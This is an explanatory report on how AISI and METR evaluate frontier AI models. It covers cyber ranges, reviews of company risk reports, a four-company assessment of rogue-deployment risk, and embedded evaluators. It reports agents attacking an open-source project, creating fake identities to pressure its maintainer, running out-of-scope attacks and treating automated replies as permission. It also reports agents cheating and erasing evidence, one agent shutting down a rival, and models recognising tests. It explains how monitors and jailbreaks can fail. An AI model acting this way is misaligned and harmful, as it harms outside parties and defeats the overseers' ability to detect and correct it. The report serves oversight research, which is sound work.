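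AISI could publish results for rival companies' restricted models on the same test, which a single developer usually cannot do. This helped with an ongoing dispute about Mythos, which Anthropic had presented as a huge advance. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber benchmarks. AISI found that GPT-5.5 could also complete "The Last Ones". This finding supports the sceptics on how far ahead Mythos was, but it also means that two companies had a model with this ability.

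### The 122 runs of July 2026

AISI's most alarming findings came from 122 runs of cyber challenges, which it carried out on seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters to find out the most they could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the intended scope of the test.

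According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19, and the other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI discovered the activity when general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic.

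The numbers do not measure how often these models would do the same for ordinary customers. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* notes that neither model was on sale in the configuration AISI used. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI listed five possible factors in the behaviour, including that it had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. Still, few people would take a request to solve a security challenge as permission to deceive a stranger.

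AISI's later test of GPT-6 Astra, before OpenAI released it, dealt with part of this objection. The institute ran the model in a simulation, so it could not attack anyone real, and again switched off its cyber classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, so unclear instructions cannot fully explain the attacks.

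GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Counting only permission requests would therefore have made GPT-6 Astra look like the most careful of the three.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, says that the institute tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reassessed their design, and could then resume most of the paused tests.

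### When every model passes

AISI spent five months building its next range, "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026 AISI announced that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

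Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models had to gain administrative control of the network's research section. AISI gave them no login details and told them only the goal. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models succeeded in every run, so they now differ only in speed and cost on this test. AISI regards the results as a lower bound on the models' capabilities.

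The result is weaker as a prediction about real networks. The simulation had automated protection but no security staff to respond, and it lacked the cloud services that most organisations use. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI plans to run separate tests starting from outside and inside the network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the simulation's design, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but it advised organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

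METR has the same difficulty with its own tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in their title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks would help, but they take time to build and are expensive to test on people.

### Models that recognise a test

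Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, casts doubt even on tests that are hard enough. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily identify METR's tasks as tests. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra results.

The 29.2% could be too low, because a model that expects someone to grade its conduct may behave better than usual or hide an ability. It could also be too high, because a model that thinks a network is fake may attack it more freely than it would a real one. Based on its reading of the transcripts and on earlier incidents, AISI said only that it was possible the model would attempt such behaviour outside a simulation.

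A model can also recognise a test without knowing what it measures. Forkast, a news site, describes an Apollo Research test for sandbagging in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the evaluators wanted. In about 70% of the samples where it tried this, it was completely wrong about the behaviour being tested. This limits how well the model could have gamed that test, but its results may still differ from its normal behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

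### The version tested and the way the company uses it

A company can change a model or its safeguards after the evaluator has finished. In six hours of expert effort, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that gets past the model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had no independent confirmation that the fix worked.

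An evaluator may also never receive the model. AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says this arrangement has been under threat. In September 2026 AISI said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In October a British minister announced that AISI was again testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all.

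Only the checklist covers how the company uses its models internally, and it relies on the company's own statements. METR wrote of GPT-5.6 Sol that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are learning to evade the company's monitoring, because finding this out requires deep access to internal systems. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes periodic assessments of a whole company as a much more promising way to assess the risk from misaligned models than testing each model at release. METR first tried these assessments with four developers.

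## Outside reviews of a company's own risk report

METR began reviewing the risk reports that companies write about themselves before it tried assessing whole companies. In these reviews, the company drafts an argument that the risk from its models is low. The reviewer reads the unredacted version, asks questions, requests more evidence and publishes a critique. METR distinguishes this from a holistic assessment, in which the evaluator builds its own case for risk or safety, as METR did when it studied four developers in early 2026.

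A review can cover matters that no test of the model would settle, such as how the company trained it. But the reviewer starts from the dangers the company chose to discuss and the evidence it chose to present.

### Anthropic's pilot report

In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk of sabotage by the company's deployed models at very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine routes to one, including a model that poisons the training data of its successors and a model that copies itself off the company's machines. Its case rested on three claims about Claude Opus 4:

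- It was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable from one interaction to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below a higher autonomy threshold. Anthropic also filled in an assurance checklist like the one METR had used for GPT-5. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview by publication, in which it found no substantial inconsistencies.

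Anthropic first answered the checklist by saying that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is good evidence that a review can catch an honest mistake, though a company that wanted to mislead METR could have repeated its first answer.

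METR agreed that the risk was low, but disagreed with Anthropic mainly about what a model can do without reasoning in words. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would have to work out any strategy for hiding its motives without verbalised reasoning, which the company considered very unlikely. METR thought this was true of complicated schemes, but that training could directly instil simple habits, such as recognising a test or leaving a bad motive out of the chain of thought. If it had, Anthropic's alignment tests would be weaker evidence than the company claimed. METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

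METR also complained that Anthropic had not explained how difficult it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data, given the company's precautions. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists three significant and nine minor ones, because Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's points by then. These changes improved Anthropic's report, but they also mean that readers of the published review don't see all the faults METR found.

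METR judged that the redactions were small, clearly marked and, on balance, justified by the two reasons Anthropic gave, which were to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets. Only two kinds of redacted information mattered to METR's conclusions. One was an estimate of how much "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, grew between an earlier model and Opus 4. The other was how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR could not directly verify the estimate, but at METR's suggestion, the public report says that Anthropic shared it.

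### Claude Opus 4.6

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) was more critical. Anthropic again claimed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR had access to five passages that the public could not see, a draft of the internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the overall risk but called several of the supporting claims weak. It recorded its view as "uncertain" on one of them, the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment tests.

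Many of those tests used artificial scenarios, and METR expected the model to recognise that they were artificial. The tests had also missed some misbehaviour. METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's time-horizon tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. This suggests that the tests could miss other problems, some possibly worse, although none of the misbehaviour found amounts to a dangerous hidden goal.

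METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had given little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which became the focus of the next review.

Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's doubts. Anthropic also told METR that one experiment, which measured how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments.

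Anthropic gave intellectual property as the reason for four of the five redactions and public safety for the fifth. METR thought that disclosing the redacted text would have harmed Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it believed some information from one passage could be released with little harm. METR's approval covers only what Anthropic wrote into the report and then removed, because METR did not judge whether the things Anthropic had told it privately belonged in the report.

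Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR wrote a second review that dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first review, because it covers the report as METR originally received it.

### The missing survey answer

The May 2026 review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, covers a different danger, that AI could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic claimed that this risk was very low in every scientific field for Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models. It treated AI research as an early proxy for the other fields and argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The model already passed most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on the staff survey.

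METR saw some material from the March review, the survey questions, a summary of Anthropic's follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results from internal monitoring of the pace of AI research. The key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five of the 16 participants initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five and afterwards wrote that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

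| | Less than 50% chance | Likely | Already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After Anthropic's follow-up | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic counted them | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One of the five had never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". It had counted the missing answer as a no. METR made the same mistake in its March review, which said that all five people had changed their answers to no. The error was discovered only when Anthropic shared more about the follow-up.

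METR rated the miscount a significant issue, which in its scheme means that it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion. Even a correct count of 16 clear noes could not have shown that the risk was very low, because the lowest answer participants could choose was "less than 50%", which covers both a 1% and a 45% chance.

METR also thought the survey might have encouraged low answers. In the title and opening line, Anthropic told staff that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher level in the company's safety policy. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

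No survey could fill the gap in the argument, because progress could speed up enormously even without full automation. For example, AI might run all the experiments and do all the engineering while people still chose the direction of research.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with the company if it had had no other evidence. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research. The miscount did not change METR's verdict because METR was no longer relying on the survey.

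METR updated its review before Anthropic's revised report was public. It assumed that Anthropic would make two corrections, stating that one person had never directly answered and adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. In the updated review, METR says it had no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence, and explains the miscount only in an appendix. As in March, METR (2026) points readers to the original. METR also recommended that future surveys include more people, use neutral wording and offer an answer such as "less than 1%".

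Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in this section. The section drew heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out.

### The August 2026 report

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026). The report covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic used internally. ITmedia links the change to behaviour in controlled tests. In one test, several agents competed in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

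Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, and its feedback led to small edits but did not change the conclusions.

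METR therefore had less to work with in October than in any earlier review, although Anthropic was now making a weaker safety claim and one of the models had never been publicly released. Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future.

### Reviewing OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 came out after the models were already in use. With gpt-oss, OpenAI asked for outside comments early enough to change its tests. It planned to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone retrain it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the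 company rated below its "High" level of dangerous capability in both fields.

METR (2025) reviewed the method but not the decision to release the model. OpenAI shared an early draft of the paper, a description of its training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

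| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check the results on ProtocolQA, a biology test, more thoroughly | Reran all models on a corrected version, because the earlier one had overstated performance |
| Fine-tune on biology data that resembles ProtocolQA | Added laboratory protocols with deliberate errors |
| Show how scores change when the model uses more computing power per answer | Published this for one test |
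| Specify the attacker's computing power, expertise and data | Set these out in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Publish clear criteria for a "High" rating, and justify them | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no criteria |

METR counted the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR counted eight. The partly addressed one may account for the difference. By METR's count, OpenAI ran two of the six additional tests METR proposed.

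OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR helped OpenAI measure gpt-oss better, but could not check whether those thresholds were sensible. This matters because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The finding that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 is therefore reassuring only if OpenAI set a sensible threshold for "High".

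OpenAI also had to approve METR's text. It asked METR to remove a comparison between the published paper and the early draft, saying drafts are confidential. The comparison was part of METR's account of how OpenAI responded to the request for criteria. METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

### What a reviewer's agreement is worth

A company that chooses which evidence a reviewer sees can win the reviewer's agreement without lying, by leaving out whatever would hurt its case. METR said it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims in the pilot, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. A company's statement that it found nothing worrying also means little unless someone looked hard, and METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers.

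Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, goes further and concludes that METR is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the company socially to meet the independence standard for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

A reviewer can demand more evidence and publish its disagreement, and METR has done both. Its questions led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained Opus 4, and in its May review METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence did not support the company's conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk was low.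 A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published either finding.

This shows that METR does not simply approve whatever it reads, but it does not solve the problem of missing evidence. A reviewer can ask only about things it has some reason to suspect, and in October 2026 METR worked from the report alone. Anthropic also had the right to veto the March, May and October reviews. A quiet veto would have been difficult in March or May, because Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way.

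METR's criticisms deserve more trust than its agreement, because a company's selection of favourable evidence could explain agreement but not criticism. The agreement is most convincing where METR relied on evidence Anthropic did not choose, such as METR's own tests and the public's experience with Opus 4.6. Public experience builds up only after release, so it comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, and it never exists for a model that stays inside the company.

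## One assessment across four companies

In February 2026 METR began a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It collected evidence on the AI agents already working inside the four companies, rather than reviewing a company's own argument.

A few months earlier, in its progress report for September to November 2025, METR had set out a plan to regularly assess whether the frontier AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control. It would assess each company as an entity and then combine the results in public reports. Such an assessment does not have to wait for a product launch, and it covers models that a company never releases.

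### From private reports to a public one

The assessment covered the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their private facts METR could publish, and METR wrote the public report using the facts they approved, its own tests and public sources. The public report is over 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

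None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR called this arrangement a meaningful improvement on earlier ones, in which it had to submit certain reports for approval. But Anthropic could still veto METR's later review of the company's risk report in October. The four companies also kept control of their private information, so they could remove evidence that would have helped readers judge a conclusion, even though they could not block the conclusion itself.

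### Means, motive and opportunity

METR assessed the risk of a rogue deployment, which is a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent might start extra copies of itself on the company's computers and leave them running after its task was over. METR organised its evidence under three headings used in criminal investigations: means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them), and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards). A rogue deployment requires all three, so strong evidence against any one of them would be reassuring.

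METR studied the agents' means with six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks. METR also drew on the companies' accounts of their own use of agents, which were doing significant engineering work.

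METR found that agents did best on tasks where progress is easy to check, such as finding security vulnerabilities or making software run faster. They did significantly worse when a task called for strategic judgement, stealth or a good model of an adversary. This helps explain METR's overall conclusion, because starting an unauthorised copy of an agent is largely a software problem, but keeping it hidden from people searching for it takes the skills that agents lacked.

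To assess motive, METR relied heavily on the 44 incidents it had collected, which it rated on two scales. Overreach measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for instance by breaking out of a test environment or using resources it was not supposed to have. Deceptiveness measures what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes a case that would score on both. An internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use a particular piece of software, then added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer. In another case, an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole in its assignment after it had been instructed not to.

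METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent could start hidden copies of itself just to complete an assignment, but it would have little reason to keep them running afterward. The motive METR found is therefore better evidence for small, short-lived rogue deployments than for lasting ones.

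METR put little weight on benchmarks meant to measure a model's propensity to misbehave. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that when a company reports good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to game them. Real incidents are better evidence because nobody staged them, but a collection of incidents includes only what someone noticed. The many cases of cheating are therefore solid evidence that agents cheat, while the absence of recorded power-seeking is weaker evidence that they don't seek power. METR also looked at the incentives that the companies' training methods create, and at experiments on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

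On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in words for hard tasks, so a monitor that reads the reasoning is likely to detect a harmful plan. METR's evidence included information on architecture from the companies, its own tests of how well models performed on four benchmarks without reasoning, and its experiments on how misleading their reasoning can be. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and had weaknesses. Most of METR's hands-on evidence about these systems came from its embedded exercise at Anthropic, which a member of Anthropic's staff had initiated separately from the pilot.

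### What the agents could have done

METR concluded that internal agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. How robust a rogue deployment has to be depends on how hard the company is trying to stop it. METR judged that agents could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

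Both limits apply only once the company has become suspicious, so they don't show how long a small rogue deployment might last if nobody was looking for it. The Hugging Face incident four months later suggests this could matter a lot, because OpenAI did not realise at first that its own models were responsible. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents eventually joined the multi-day attack. The incident doesn't refute METR's conclusion, which concerned earlier agents and companies that were actively investigating.

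METR wrote in its June 2026 progress report that the breadth and depth of this work let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. This claim has some merit, because METR had based its forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on one company's unverified answers about one model, and now it had four companies' internal models and incident records. It still relied on the companies' word for some important facts, such as how they had trained their models' reasoning.

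METR also expected its conclusion to go out of date quickly. It predicted that rogue deployments could plausibly become much more robust in the coming months unless alignment, security and monitoring improved. When METR published in May, the evidence was already two months old.

### The terms METR accepted

In a long footnote to the executive summary, METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and discloses what it had conceded to the companies:

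- A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its private information, for any reason, without METR announcing it. METR calls this a silent exit.
- Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted this in the report only where it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.
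- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its core assessment.
- It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

METR accepted these terms mainly because its work depends on strong relationships with the companies. It says this affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit option, and smaller decisions along the way. The process also had no established template, and staff at each company had to put substantial effort into developing it with METR. A company that could leave only in public might well have refused to join, and METR had no power to make it. Because companies could leave silently, readers cannot know whether another one took part and then left.

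One reader of the summary on Substack commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This was probably true in early 2026, but companies need evaluators more now that they have promised to use them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But the companies still choose which evaluators to let in, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access still depends on company policy.

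METR says that it stands by its claims and conclusions despite these terms. It says that the companies removed some interesting details that supported its key claims, but that the claims did not depend on them. According to METR, the unflattering statements it dropped were not particularly relevant to its core assessment, and the comments it received in the final week led only to minor changes. In its redaction summary statement, METR adds that, except where the report explicitly notes otherwise, no company removed anything else important to its conclusions.

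This defence is reasonable, but it relies on METR's judgement about what was important, which METR describes as subjective. METR had seen everything the companies later removed, so it could remain convinced without a particular example, but a sceptical reader who never saw that example might have needed it.

Nearly all of the concessions favour the companies, so they are more likely to have made the report too gentle than too harsh. METR still published its finding that agents could start rogue deployments, which no company would have wanted. The reassuring finding, that agents could not make those deployments robust, deserves more caution because readers cannot check it against any weaknesses the companies redacted. METR did take the redacted material into account in reaching its view, so the redactions mainly affect readers who want to form their own.

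### What four companies show that one cannot

A study of one company can't show whether that company's problems are unusual. METR found agents cheating and hiding the evidence at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the cause is more likely to be current training methods in general than something particular to how one company trains its models. Cheating in METR's own tests also supports this explanation.

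Assessing several companies is even more useful when the findings are reassuring. METR ruled out long chains of unwritten reasoning in the most capable model at each of the four companies. If it had checked only Anthropic, another company could have been using a model that reasons at length in a form no monitor can read, and nobody outside would have known. A good report on the most careful company reveals little about the danger to the public, which depends heavily on the least careful developer because one serious failure could be catastrophic.

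Studying several companies at once can also lead to more disclosure. A company may let METR publish an awkward fact about "one developer" that it would have redacted if the report had named it. METR avoided publishing comparisons, but because it could see all four sets of answers, it could recognise when one company's monitoring was weaker than another's, which is hard to judge from a single example.

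No Chinese developer took part in the assessment, and neither did xAI, although xAI has given METR access to models for other work. METR's conclusions about the limits on what agents could do may therefore not hold for companies with weaker security or less monitoring.

### What pooling hides

Because the results are combined, readers cannot tell which company has which problem. METR's statement that monitoring varied in quality implies that some of the four did worse than others, but a regulator who wanted to act on this would not know which ones. The public also cannot credit the company with the best monitoring or press the one with the worst to improve. Each company received a private report on its own results but has no obligation to show it to anyone.

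The main conclusion in METR's summary doesn't separate the companies either. It describes what "internal agents" plausibly could have done, which could mean that the risk was about the same at all four companies, or that one company's agents came much closer than the others to a robust rogue deployment. The first would call for rules that cover the whole industry, and the second for urgent attention to one developer.

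Pooling also makes the evidence look more even across the companies than it was. METR had tested monitoring from the inside at only one of the four, and did not do so at OpenAI until later in the year. Some incidents are attributed to named companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but the number of incidents is a poor basis for ranking the four, because a company that looks hard for misbehaviour and reports it candidly will appear to have more of it.

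Publishing four separate reports would have solved much of this, but it might have ended the pilot, since any company that expected to come last could have withdrawn silently. METR thinks future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. Cotra wants more of the underlying evidence to be public, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. The pilot gave the public METR's judgement and some of the evidence behind it, but little that would let anyone judge a particular company.

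### Whether METR has repeated it

METR said in May that it tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. By late November it had not published a second four-company assessment or announced that one had begun, though one could be under way in private. The pilot's report came out about three months after the work started, so a report on a second round that began in the autumn might not appear until 2027.

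METR's next large assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at a single company in more depth and examined how much AI was speeding up research there. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* now proposes similar work to developers in general. METR would analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training might be suppressing signs of worse misalignment. It would also examine whether the developer's agents could get away with serious harm, and how much automation is accelerating capability growth. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR wants developers to allow private interviews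 with staff and to disclose redactions and limits on access. The pilot's undisclosed exits and unmarked redactions would fit badly with that last request.

If several companies agreed to such terms, METR could combine the results as it did in the pilot, with better evidence from each. So far only Anthropic has given METR access on this scale. The latest independent assessment of rogue deployments across Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore covers only the agents of March 2026. METR expected the assessment's reassuring half to weaken within months.

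## Evaluators working inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an independent evaluator who works inside a company with access to its internal systems, documents and staff. METR's assessment of four companies drew on hands-on tests of monitoring at only one, Anthropic, where a METR researcher had spent three weeks as an embedded evaluator. METR and Redwood Research ran a similar exercise at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors.

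### What working inside adds

An outside reviewer depends on the company for evidence. When Anthropic miscounted the answers to its staff survey, METR at first repeated the mistake. An evaluator with access to the survey records could have counted the 16 answers directly.

Evaluators with access to code can check claims about monitoring in the same way. If a company states in a risk report that a monitor reads every action an agent takes, an embedded evaluator can check the code, then run an agent and see what the monitor records. Embedded evaluators can also read internal documents to learn what staff knew when they made a decision, and ask staff about what nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that they can watch models develop during training and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments, neither of which is possible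 for a tester who receives a finished model two weeks before release.

Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators to identify blind spots, which may be their most valuable contribution. METR's assurance checklist covers only problems that METR thought of in advance, and someone who talks to engineers every day may come across others. The two completed exercises are little help in judging how often this would happen, because both were set up to examine the company's monitoring.

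### Three weeks at each company

David Rein, the evaluator working inside Anthropic, red-teamed part of the systems that monitor and restrict the company's internal agents, attacking them to find weaknesses. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and that its staff answered questions and gave feedback throughout. Anthropic had described many of these systems in its risk report on Opus 4.6, so Rein directly tested some of what METR's review of that report had assessed on paper. METR published the review on 12 March and Rein's results two weeks later. METR concluded that nothing he found severely undermined the risk report's major claims. The exercise also produced transcripts of agents making covert attacks, which a company can use to test later versions of a monitor.

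The OpenAI exercise ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site. These precautions make leaks less likely, but an engineer with doubts about the monitoring might not raise them in front of a colleague.

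Both exercises found weaknesses in the companies' monitoring. The companies have since patched some of them, although METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes. The fixes need testing too, because a company can wrongly believe it has fixed a problem.

Finding the weaknesses does not show that any agent had exploited them. A researcher who can read the monitoring code has knowledge that an agent may lack, and METR had judged agents relatively poor at stealth. Three weeks is also too short to rule out other weaknesses, especially when the researcher examines only part of the system.

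OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, but METR and Redwood agreed to give the public only a broad summary, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. Much of this secrecy is justified on security grounds, but readers have to take the evaluators' word for how serious the problems were. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, says METR and Redwood intended the pilot to show what giving outsiders deep access could look like, not to provide full public transparency about the system.

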